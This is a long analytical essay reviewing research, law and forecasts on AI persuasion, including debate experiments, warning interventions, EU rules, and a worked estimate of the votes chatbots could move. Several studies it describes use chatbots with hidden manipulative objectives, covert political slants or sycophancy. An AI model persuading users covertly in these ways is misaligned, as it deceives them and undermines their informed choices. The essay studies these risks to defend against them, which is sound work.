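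Zhao and colleagues paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for a single day, and blocked 36 websites in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) more in the two-week group. Two weeks after the trial ended, it was still 0.16 SD lower than in the other group. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks. During the break, some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead. Participants knew which group they were in, and more people dropped out of the one-day group, so there is reason for some caution about the small effect.

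The reduction in loneliness was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but was unrelated to how much time they spent on it each day. This could mean that a chatbot's influence builds up over years, as people ask it more of the small questions they used to ask each other. No three-week trial would detect that. But Zhao and colleagues could not randomise when someone had opened an account, and people who joined early may differ from later users in many ways. The trial also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably missed those who depend on it most.

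## Rival persuaders, learned resistance and legal limits

In nearly all of these experiments, one AI system tried to persuade people without competition from another persuader. Over a decade or two, opponents will build their own persuasive AI, people will grow warier of chatbots or more used to them, and lawmakers and developers will restrict some uses. These reactions could cancel much of the effect that researchers have measured, or leave the advantage with whoever faces the least opposition.

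### When opposing persuaders cancel out

Suppose two campaigns have equally good chatbots, each able to move a listener by 10 points, and each talks to a random tenth of the voters. Average opinion moves one point in each direction and ends up where it started. As a rough rule,

net shift = (A's reach × A's effect) − (B's reach × B's effect),

where reach is the share of voters who have the conversation. The rule assumes that meeting one chatbot doesn't change how people respond to the other. Equal technology isn't enough for the effects to cancel. If A reaches 10% of voters and B only 4%, A gains 0.6 points with the same model.

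Models also differ in persuasiveness. Chen and colleagues found Claude generally the most persuasive and Grok the least, so a campaign that had to use the weaker model would be at a disadvantage. But unequal reach seems the more lasting problem, because a campaign can usually switch models in days, while a long contact list or a large group of loyal users may take years to build.

A net shift of zero can also conceal growing polarization if each side's chatbot talks mostly to people who already lean its way. The two groups move further apart while the average stays the same. Campaigns have some reason to seek out opponents, since the chatbots in the 2024 election experiment shifted opponents' views more than supporters'. But opponents are probably also the least likely to reply.

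Arguments are harder for rivals to answer when they can't see them. A misleading television advertisement is public, so an opponent or a journalist can rebut it the next day. A chatbot's arguments appear only on the user's screen and may differ from one user to the next. If most people used the same assistant and it had a slant, a rival would have to guess what it had told them and then get them to open another app.

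### Experiments with two opposed AI systems

Researchers have tested how people react to opposing AI systems, but for a different purpose. In AI safety, "debate" is a proposed way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which answer is right. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct.

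Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. In 448 sessions they questioned two copies of GPT-4o that disagreed, and in another 448 they questioned one. Splitting the single-adviser sessions by whether the adviser was right shows how much depended on it:

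| Who the person talked to | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposed AI systems | 63% | 70% |
| One AI system arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One AI system arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

The single adviser's overall result was poor (60%) because it was designed to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. A truthful adviser with no opponent did better than a debate, and a misleading one did far worse. To match the debate, a single adviser would have to argue for the right answer about 70% of the time, assuming its success didn't depend on its reputation. An opponent is therefore most useful when the adviser is unreliable or has an interest in the answer.

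People changed their answer in 24% to 28% of the debates between the two opponents, compared with 35% to 38% of the sessions with one adviser, but the changes in the debates were more often for the better. Among people with mainstream views, 9% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 23% of single-adviser sessions. The sceptics also gained from debate, but for them its advantage over a single adviser could have been due to chance.

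*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific topics such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned one adviser. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the groups were small (about 90 and 80 people, judging by the percentages) and the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. The difference between the groups' final scores could easily be chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that result was far from statistically significant.

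In both studies, one side had the advantage of being right. Neither covered political preferences, where each side may have good arguments, so they can't show whether two equally skilled persuaders would leave opinion on a basic income unchanged. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that argues for a basic income, one that argues against it, or both in succession, and comparing their opinions after a month.

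### Who supplies the arguments

In *Sophistry on steroids*, McKenna (2025) worries more about who supplies the arguments in a debate than about which side wins. Nobody can think of every consideration on every issue, so people depend on friends, newspapers, universities and think tanks for arguments. McKenna calls this supply the "marketplace of arguments" and wants it to offer a fair sample of the good arguments on each side. Until recently, making an argument and getting it published took work, which limited how much anyone could contribute. An AI system can produce thousands of arguments in minutes, and only a handful of companies can build the most capable systems. Those companies could end up deciding which arguments people encounter, even if they mean well and every argument is sound.

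This doesn't require AI to be unusually persuasive. When McKenna wrote, the evidence suggested that AI systems were about as persuasive as people. The contests with champion debaters have since made that look like an underestimate.

The best reply starts from McKenna's own comparison with the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught argument for a fee and could make a case for either side. A chatbot will likewise argue that eating meat is wrong, and then that it is fine, for anyone who asks. Its customers therefore choose most of the arguments it produces, rather than the company that builds it, and those customers disagree with one another.

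The barriers to entry may also be lower than McKenna supposes, since a small model caught up with GPT-4o and Ballot Brief is a one-man website.

AI can even widen the range of arguments people hear. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomised experiments in which a bot joined ten-minute group discussions, mostly among five people, about whether to use AI in healthcare. The bot broadened the range of arguments, even when participants knew it was an AI.

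The reply works well for people who ask to hear both sides. It works less well for someone who asks which side is right, because the assistant then has to weigh the arguments or decline to, and its developer largely determines how it responds. McKenna's concern is therefore most convincing when applied to the default answers of the two or three most popular assistants. Large amounts of persuasive text from campaigns seem less dangerous, since most people won't read it.

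### What warnings can do

People might also learn to resist AI persuaders. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested a simple defence, a few sentences shown before a conversation. The sentences explained that language models can sound confident while presenting one side of an issue, and that someone can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate.

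In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed denser housing with GPT-4.1, which appealed to either facts or emotions. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's initial view unless that view was close to neutral. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

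The warnings clearly helped, but "about half" is too precise an estimate of their effect, because it depends on how one combines the experiments. People without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warnings reduced the change by 2.1 points, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. That ratio isn't exact either, because the two averages give the experiments different weights. Orchinik and Rand also had no group that talked about something neutral, so some of the 8.4 points may be ordinary drift towards the middle of the scale. No warning could prevent such drift, so if it occurred, the warnings removed a larger share of the real persuasion.

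Other researchers have tried warning people during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that labelled and explained emotionally manipulative tactics such as flattery, and named the incentive they might serve. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective. In ordinary use, an interface would also have to avoid flagging honest advice, which the experiment couldn't test because every participant talked to the manipulative chatbot.

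The smaller experiment in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people can resist manipulation without recognising it. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them. When an animated dog warned them as the steering occurred, they followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% without the dog. Warning people beforehand made no significant difference, nor did requiring them to write a response to each alert. Yet 80% never flagged a manipulative message. Participants flagged sycophancy least often (4% of the time) and followed it most often (77%).

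Training people to resist AI persuasion has also shown some promise. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise of about 15 minutes in which people act as a language model being trained. The exercise made them less susceptible to AI persuasion in several realistic situations. It also improved their self-reported knowledge of AI, but this didn't explain their resistance, and their trust in AI didn't change. Schools could teach a similar exercise without understanding exactly why it works, but they would need to know whether the effect lasts a year.

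None of these experiments tested that. People who see the same notice every day tend to stop reading it, and a company's persuader could adapt to a warning in ways the laboratory versions didn't.

### Arguing back

Warnings seem to work better in politics than elsewhere. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on readers choosing e-books, and banners about flattery didn't reduce the influence of a sycophantic chatbot. This may be because people resist persuasion partly by arguing, and they need a position to defend. A reader with no favourite among five novels has no position to defend, and someone whose chatbot agrees with them has nobody to argue against.

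Tomaino and Jung found, in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, that people argue less when they believe they are talking to an AI, using "but" and "however" less often and giving fewer reasons for their own view. This matters because someone who answers an objection has to find another reason for what they already think. A person who says that morning exercise gives them energy, and then has to defend that against the case for evenings, may become more attached to mornings.

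The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that the AI could change its mind, when they gave people the goal of persuading it, and when the message was one-way. All three results fit the explanation that people usually see no point in arguing with a machine.

Warnings may make people argue again. In the ChatGPT experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, people who read the strongest warning about bias against their party wrote more and argued more, but weren't noticeably more dismissive. They were also persuaded less, though the data can't prove that arguing was the cause.

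AI may also have an advantage in persuasion because people trust it to be neutral. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes research by Tormala and Lu in which people were more open to an opposing message when they thought an AI had written it. They thought an AI was better informed and less biased than a person, and less intent on persuading them.

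That reputation could change. Most people in the ChatGPT experiment who received no warning didn't have strong opinions about the chatbot's politics, but politicians in both American parties have begun to accuse AI systems of bias. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 may therefore have taken place when the public was unusually trusting. Even so, the strongest warning removed only 28% of the chatbot's persuasive effect, so a loss of trust alone would leave most of it in place.

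### The price of distrust

Blanket distrust would also block accurate information, and the same experiment provides direct evidence of this. ChatGPT was instructed to remain truthful when discussing misconceptions, such as the idea that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 with the strongest warning. Among people who had strongly believed the misconception, 34% completely reversed their view without the warning and 22% did so with it.

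The wording of a warning seems to matter. DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested an even-handed notice that AI systems can be biased and that people should treat them as helpful tools. The partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this notice did, and the strongest one slightly lowered people's general trust in chatbots. Orchinik and Rand's warning, which mentioned manipulation but no party, had no detectable effect on general trust. That is encouraging, but general trust is only an indirect measure, and Orchinik and Rand's chatbots argued about questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. They therefore couldn't test whether the warning would make someone reject a correct fact about vaccines.

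The missing experiment would show people the same warning and then have them talk to either an honest persuader or a deceptive one. A good warning would reduce the deceptive persuader's effect much more than the honest one's. Evidence from older media is somewhat encouraging. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, found that teaching people about manipulative tactics improved their ability to tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. However, people in those experiments mostly judged fixed posts, while a chatbot can mix one slanted remark into an hour of good advice.

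Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, expects trust to correct itself, because people will trust models less if someone fills them with invented facts. But people first have to find out that the facts are invented, and listeners in the contest with the debaters were poor at noticing false claims. Trust is more likely to respond to scandals and to what politicians say about AI companies, which may have little to do with how accurate a particular chatbot is.

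People who distrust one assistant may also switch to another that shares their politics. They would then be wary only of the chatbots more likely to challenge them.

### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI since February 2025, but only when several conditions are all met. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make one they otherwise wouldn't have. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

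A company can break the rule without intending to distort anyone's decisions, because the Act covers effects as well as aims. But the condition of significant harm excludes most of the cases researchers have studied. A reader steered towards a slightly worse novel has not suffered significant harm, and neither has a voter who changes their mind about a basic income. The European Commission's guidelines also place lawful persuasion outside the ban. The ban fits a chatbot that secretly pushes people in debt towards ruinous loans much better than one that quietly favours a political party.

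McKenna describes another problem with any rule based on harm, since people who disagree about the facts will disagree about whether it applies. If a health ministry uses a persuasive chatbot to promote a new vaccine, people who think the vaccine is safe will see a public service, while those who don't will see manipulation that endangers children. Enforcing the rule could then become another political fight.

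The Act treats systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. That category could include a campaign's texting system, but probably not a general assistant that voters happen to ask for advice. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

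### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required providers to design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. American states have a patchwork of similar rules:

- California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Clear disclosure protects the bot's operator.
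- Maine passed a law in 2025 against commercial chatbots that could mislead a reasonable customer into thinking they are human, unless the business says otherwise.
- New York requires AI companions to remind users that they aren't human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours in a long one. California has required such reminders for users known to be minors since January 2026.
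- Utah requires mental health chatbots to identify any advertisement in a conversation and disclose who sponsors it.

These rules stop a machine from passing as a person, but they may do little to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), one-way policy messages moved people's views by 9.7 points on average, and labelling them as AI-written made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the labels. If Tomaino is right about conversations, telling people they are talking to an AI could even make them easier to persuade, because they would argue less. But Chen and colleagues found no such difference in their earlier experiment, so a disclosure rule probably has little effect in either direction once the conversation has begun.

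Most of the cases that matter for long-run influence involve assistants whose users already know they are machines:

| Case | EU ban on manipulation | Rules on disclosing an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday assistant with a hidden political instruction | Unlikely to apply, because significant harm is hard to show | Already met |
| Shopping chatbot that hides its sponsors | Unlikely for cheap products, more plausible for loans or medicines | Already met |
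| Campaign system that texts voters | Only if it deceives people and causes significant harm | Apply |
| Accounts posing as people in online forums | Possible if the deception does significant harm | Apply in the EU; in California, for sales and votes |
| Flattering personal adviser | Doubtful, since nobody may have intended the flattery | Already met |
| Website written to influence chatbots' answers | Unlikely to apply | Don't apply |

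Ordinary consumer law fills part of the gap. Both the EU and the United States restrict hidden advertising, so a company that secretly sold places in its chatbot's recommendations could be breaking the law whatever the AI rules require. There is no equivalent protection against hidden political slants. Because the American constitution strongly protects political speech, Congress or a state probably could not impose an outright ban on AI systems arguing for a candidate.

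A rule could instead require an assistant to disclose any instruction to persuade. Orchinik and Rand's second experiment comes close to testing this, since it told some people which way the AI would argue. Their attitudes changed 3.5 points less than those of people who got no warning. The general warning reduced the change by almost as much, 3.2 points, so telling people the direction had no detectable additional effect. The main benefit of such a rule might be that it makes secret instructions to persuade illegal and gives employees who know about them something to report.

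### What developers have promised

The largest developers also publish safety frameworks, which set the levels of dangerous capability at which they would add safeguards or hold a model back. They have not agreed on whether the frameworks should cover persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, covered it alongside cyberattacks and weapons. The company removed persuasion in April 2025 and relied instead on its usage rules, which barred political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations of misuse. Under the revised framework, persuasiveness alone would not have delayed a model's release.

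Google DeepMind moved the other way in September 2025, when it added a level for harmful manipulation. The level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. Anthropic's framework has focused on dangers such as weapons and automated AI research, but its usage policy forbids deceptive interference in elections.

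European rules have narrowed these differences somewhat. A code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four large-scale risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess a risk related to the one it had dropped three months earlier.

The danger is difficult to measure. Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative cues do not reliably predict persuasion, so a developer that counts them could approve a very persuasive model and hold back an ineffective one. Experiments with people measure persuasion better, but they take longer and usually end after one conversation.

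The frameworks are also designed mainly to stop people outside the company from misusing a model. They offer little protection when the company itself wants to use the model to influence people, as critics suspected of xAI when it kept adjusting Grok's politics.

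## From one conversation to a whole society: a worked estimate

A rough forecast of what a campaign could achieve with AI persuaders takes only a few multiplications:

votes gained = people contacted × take-up × effect per conversation × persistence − votes that rivals gain in the same way.

Suppose a campaign invites 50 million Americans to talk to its chatbot, and 1% of them do. The conversation raises the share who would vote for its candidate by 5 percentage points, and a third of that lasts until election day. Before subtracting anything for rivals, the campaign gains

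50,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × ⅓ ≈ 8,300 votes.

If 30% of people accept the invitation, the gain is 250,000 votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so 8,300 votes could decide an election if they were all in the right state. Spread evenly over fifty states, they come to about 170 per state.

### Where the numbers come from

The 50 million and the 30% are illustrative assumptions. Companies that send text messages to voters have reported figures close to the 1%.

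The 5-point figure is near the top of the range found in the 2024 American election experiment. According to a news summary, *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, the pro-Harris chatbot won over about one in 21 people who had not supported her (4.8 points), and the pro-Trump chatbot won over about one in 35 who had not supported him (2.9 points). In Canada and Poland, roughly one participant in ten reported a changed vote. The one-third figure for persistence assumes that voting intentions fade as fast as participants' ratings of the candidates did.

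| What people experienced | Effect at the time | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems in the contests with debaters | 12.9 points on a policy rating | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
| Six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot, likely Trump voters (AEI) | 3.9 points on a candidate rating | About a third, after a month |
| Chat about college fees for immigrants (Chen and colleagues) | About 13 pp more support | About 5 pp after five weeks |
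| Open chat about a basic income (Velez and colleagues) | 21 pp in a hypothetical vote | Not measured |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion (same trial) | 1 pp in a hypothetical vote | Not measured |

Only the last three rows count people who switched sides, so only they could go into the formula directly. Chen and colleagues' 5 points were what remained after five weeks, so applying the factor of a third to them would count the same forgetting twice. Without that factor, their figure gives a gain of 25,000 votes at 1% take-up.

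Other inputs are defensible too, and they give very different answers.

| | Low | Illustration | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-up | 0.2% | 1% | 30% (assumed) |
| Effect per conversation | 3 pp | 5 pp | 10 pp |
| Share persisting until the vote | One seventh | One third | All (assumed) |
| Votes from 50 million contacts | About 430 | About 8,300 | 1.5 million |

The low take-up figure comes from a campaign that Tadepalli describes, in which 1.7% of voters replied to a chatbot's texts and 10% to 20% of those stayed for an hour or more. The high estimate is 3,500 times the low one. Take-up accounts for a factor of 150, persistence for 7 and the effect of each conversation for just over 3. Forecasters who agree about how persuasive chatbots are can therefore still differ a hundredfold in their estimates of the effect on an election.

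The high estimate is probably unrealistic, because the formula treats the inputs as independent. The methods that reach the most people, such as a passing remark from an everyday assistant, persuade much less than a full conversation. The people who accept an invitation to talk politics may also have the firmest views.

Low take-up also limits what better models can achieve. At 1% take-up, a chatbot that permanently converted everyone it talked to would gain at most 500,000 votes from 50 million contacts.

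Rivals reduce all these totals. An equally good chatbot with 20 million contacts would win back 3,300 of the 8,300 votes. Even with equal numbers of contacts, the effects might not cancel out. Chen and colleagues tested seven newer models and found them substantially more persuasive when arguing for the Democratic position than for the Republican one. The test covered only two issues, so the difference may come from those issues rather than from the parties.

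### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues used the same distinction between reaching people and convincing them to estimate the cost of persuading voters with chatbots. Earlier tests by AI companies had covered only how well chatbots convince people. Chen and colleagues measured this in survey experiments, then ran two sets of advertisements on Meta's platforms to find out what it costs to reach people. Both sets invited people to chat, and one offered a dollar for doing so. They also worked out the price of hiring people on Prolific.

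Dividing the cost of a conversation by its effect gives the cost per persuaded voter. For the unpaid advertisement, that is $3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter | Voters it could persuade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, people hired on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 | 5,500 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 | 57,000 |
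| Chatbot, unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 | Not estimated |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 | 21,000 a month |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the study, as published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026, gives a range of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter. A persuaded voter here is one more person who supports lower college fees for immigrants a month later. Changing someone's vote for president would presumably cost more.

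The chatbots' price advantage depends almost entirely on the assumption that the video ad would keep only 1% of its experimental effect among ordinary YouTube viewers. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate this share, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, reasoning that real campaigns usually have tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. At the median, the ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. It would be cheaper than every chatbot method if it kept more than about 2% of its experimental effect.

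The researchers applied no such discount to the chatbot, and they acknowledge that this may be too generous. People recruited through the Meta advertisements were less willing to engage than those on Prolific.

Velez and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the discount's size. One conversation about a basic income moved Prolific participants by 0.56 standard deviations (SD) with DeepSeek's model and 0.82 SD with Claude. One open conversation moved the registered voters in their eight-week trial by 0.36 SD, or 44% to 64% of the Prolific effects. Applying that discount to the two Meta methods would raise their cost to between about $80 and $170, so the chatbot might have no advantage.

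Newer models lower the cost. In the later experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chat about college fees raised support by 20 points, compared with about 13 in the first study. If the same share of the effect lasted, the Prolific price would fall from $48 to $31.

Recruiting enough people would be harder than paying them. Prolific has around 110,000 active American users, so a campaign would quickly run out of people to hire. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered a dollar, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. The true number could be lower, because a university ran the advertisement and people tend to respond better to universities than to other senders.

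The figure of 73 people in about 8,000 that *Science* reported in August 2026 evidently also comes from this test. The test measures how people respond to an advertisement from a stranger, and provides little evidence of how they would respond to an assistant they already use.

### A large effect on a few people or a small one on many

The company that runs an assistant doesn't have to buy attention. The eight-week trial measured open and covert persuasion with the same hypothetical vote, so it allows a rough comparison between a campaign and such a company.

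If 1% of people have the open conversation, its 21-point effect averages 0.21 points across the population. The covert effect of 1 point is already an average over everyone who used the slanted assistant, including those who never came across the argument. If the whole population used that assistant, covert persuasion would change nearly five times as many votes as the open conversation.

That comparison is fragile, because the covert effect could be zero or several times larger than the estimate.

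People also use different assistants, and covert persuasion would match the average effect of open persuasion only if 21% of the population used the slanted assistant. About half of American adults use chatbots, so a single company would need more than two-fifths of chatbot users. The threshold falls if the open effect fades while regular reminders sustain the covert effect. If a third of the open effect remained, its average would drop to 0.07 points, and a company whose assistant reached 7% of the population could match it.

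A campaign can therefore have a large effect only on people who agree to talk, while a popular assistant could matter more even if its effect on each person were too small for the trial to measure properly.

### The sceptics' evidence

Several writers argued in the autumn of 2026 that persuasion in the laboratory mostly fails to carry over outside it. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing an opinion they already have is harder.

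Tadepalli looked for traces of AI persuasion in the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. Before the election, the essay *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* predicted that one party would do most of the AI campaigning and might gain a systematic advantage from it, with the Republicans best placed. The Republicans lost heavily. Tadepalli argues that effective AI messages should have produced a late swing towards them that the polls partly missed, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

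Covert operations by foreign governments have done little better. OpenAI's first report on such operations covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, according to Tadepalli. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Faked images and videos also seem to have had less effect than feared. Kotran had earlier warned that they could cause a series of crises, but *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) cites a Harvard report that found no standout case of one misleading a group of voters by late October.

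*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) argues that people in persuasion-heavy industries use language models about as much as other office workers do, while programmers use them far more. If AI systems could already do most of a salesperson's or campaigner's work, employers would presumably have adopted them faster.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper by political scientists, expects that most people will go on seeing little political news and that AI will reinforce existing habits more than it changes them.

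Advertisements and fake videos can't answer objections, so their failure is weak evidence about conversational AI. The low reply rates to campaign texts are more direct evidence, and they support Simon's argument about attention.

The election result is a much weaker test than it appears. If 110 million people vote, a gain of 250,000 votes is about 0.2% of the total. Even if all of those voters switched from the opponent, the margin would change by less than half a point, and the polls were off by four points. The lack of a swing is evidence against a large effect, but it can't distinguish the illustration's 8,300 votes from the 250,000, or either from zero. It also doesn't show that the Republicans' advertisements did nothing, since the party might have lost by more without them.

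Velez and colleagues point out that results from the laboratory and from everyday life have long differed. The psychologist Carl Hovland was trying to reconcile them in 1959.

### What a quiet election leaves open

The sceptics' evidence mainly concerns persuaders that first have to get people's attention. It doesn't set an upper limit on the influence of an assistant that already has someone's attention because it has become their main source of information.

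*AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Huxiu, argues that if AI platforms became the single way into search, shopping and political information, small effects in each conversation could add up to great power through scale and repetition. It also warns that people had similar fears about earlier media and often exaggerated the effects.

Some real effects may also not be public yet. *AI and the Future of American Politics* suggests that the most important uses of AI in the midterms may not become known until 2027 or later. This has happened before with Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy whose use of voters' Facebook data became a worldwide scandal only in 2018, more than a year after the 2016 US presidential election.

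The weakness of this reply is that its supporters can repeat it after every quiet election. They could make it testable by predicting, for example, that as people get more of their political information from assistants, the opinions of those who use differently slanted assistants will drift apart. If many people came to rely on assistants this way and no drift appeared after several years, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

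The sceptics' own reasoning suggests that the effect could be large in some countries. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* makes an exception for states that control the development of AI, which could build their preferred narratives into the technology. If the government approved every assistant in a country, its reach would be close to total and its rivals would reach almost no one. The formula would then give a large number even if the effect per person were small.

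### What the multiplication leaves out

The formula counts only people who talk to a chatbot, but they also talk to one another. Suppose each person who changes their mind persuades r others on average, each of whom does the same. The total is then

direct effect ÷ (1 − r).

With r at 0.2, the 8,300 votes become 10,400, and with r at 0.8 they become about 42,000. If r reached 1, the change would keep spreading until there was no one left to persuade. Nobody has measured r for AI persuasion. Follow-up surveys already reflect any influence friends had in talking participants out of their new opinions, but they don't measure whether participants changed their friends' opinions.

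How far a chatbot's arguments spread probably depends on their content. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The conversations could change belief substantially in both directions. Arguments against the theory also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterward, but arguments for it had little effect on the posts. A later correction reversed the increase in belief. Falsehoods from a chatbot may therefore spread less readily than accurate corrections, though writing a mock post is very different from arguing with a relative.

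Assistants may also lean the same way. If five equally popular assistants each moved their users by about 1 point in a random direction, their effects would partly cancel, and the population would typically move by about 0.45 points (1 ÷ √5). If similar training gave all five the same lean, the population would move by the full point. A shared lean would also be harder to find, because researchers who compared the users of different assistants would see no difference.

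Tomaino began his research by asking whether AI's biases could eventually become people's own. People's reluctance to argue with a machine would help a shared bias spread. Kotran considers a more hopeful possibility, whether chatbots could pull everyone towards moderate views, and answers "Definitely maybe". If they did, the average view could stay the same while extreme views became less common.

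Politicians would adapt too. If assistants made a basic income more popular, a party that opposed it could adopt a cheaper version and win back its voters. The election result would stay the same but the policy would change, so vote counts would not show the assistants' effect. A candidate might also drop a promise because chatbots describe it badly, before any voter has changed their mind. Companies could also design products around what shopping assistants tend to recommend.

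Linch is sceptical about today's systems but believes that AI could soon become much better at social influence than the most gifted human politicians and founders of religious movements. An AI system that was also good at capturing attention and changing what people think others believe would increase take-up and the number of people each listener goes on to persuade, as well as the effect of each conversation. It could then exceed the limit of 500,000 votes that applies to a perfect debater with few listeners.

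### Feedback between the economy, culture and the state

Over decades, the results of persuasion could also affect who is able to persuade. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe such a loop in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work to function. About 70% of the US economy is consumer spending, and roughly 60% goes to pay for labour. If AI systems replaced much of that labour, people would lose income and bargaining power.

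Persuasion is one way the economy can influence government and culture. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion in favour of replacement, which would bring them more profit and influence. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to represent its citizens, and AI could also give it more control over what they see and believe. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose their influence, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

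Their argument doesn't depend on any single conversation being very persuasive, because a small advantage can grow. Suppose AI gives one side an advantage of 1 point, and winning lets that side increase the advantage by 10% every two years. After twenty years, the advantage is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 points. If opponents and regulators instead reduce it by 10% every two years, it falls to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 points over the same period. After the first two years, the advantages in the two cases differ by only 0.2 points, which no existing study of AI persuasion could detect.

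Kulveit and colleagues explain why such a loop might exist but don't estimate how strong it is. Other loops work in the opposite direction. An owner who biases an assistant too openly can lose users, and an industry that displaces workers gives politicians a reason to campaign against it. The midterms are slight evidence against a strong loop at present, since the party that outspent its opponents about nine to one on AI advertisements lost. The loop becomes more dangerous if AI companies no longer depend on customers who can leave, or if governments no longer depend on voters who can remove them.

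### Measurements that would narrow the range

Take-up is the best thing to measure first, because it accounts for most of the disagreement and is cheap to measure. A campaign that invited 10,000 randomly selected voters could estimate a take-up of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. Velez and colleagues recommend that evaluations of AI persuasion measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use, as well as how well it works. AI companies could help by publishing monthly figures, based on consistent definitions, for how often their assistants recommend a candidate, policy or product.

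Measuring the covert effect would require a much bigger trial. With 2,566 people, the typical chance error in the hypothetical vote was 1.36 points. A trial would need about 37,000 people, more than fourteen times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect. A company could recruit that many users in a day, but it would need their consent, and telling them about the experiment might make them more suspicious than ordinary users. Surveys after one, six and twelve months would show how much of any effect lasts.

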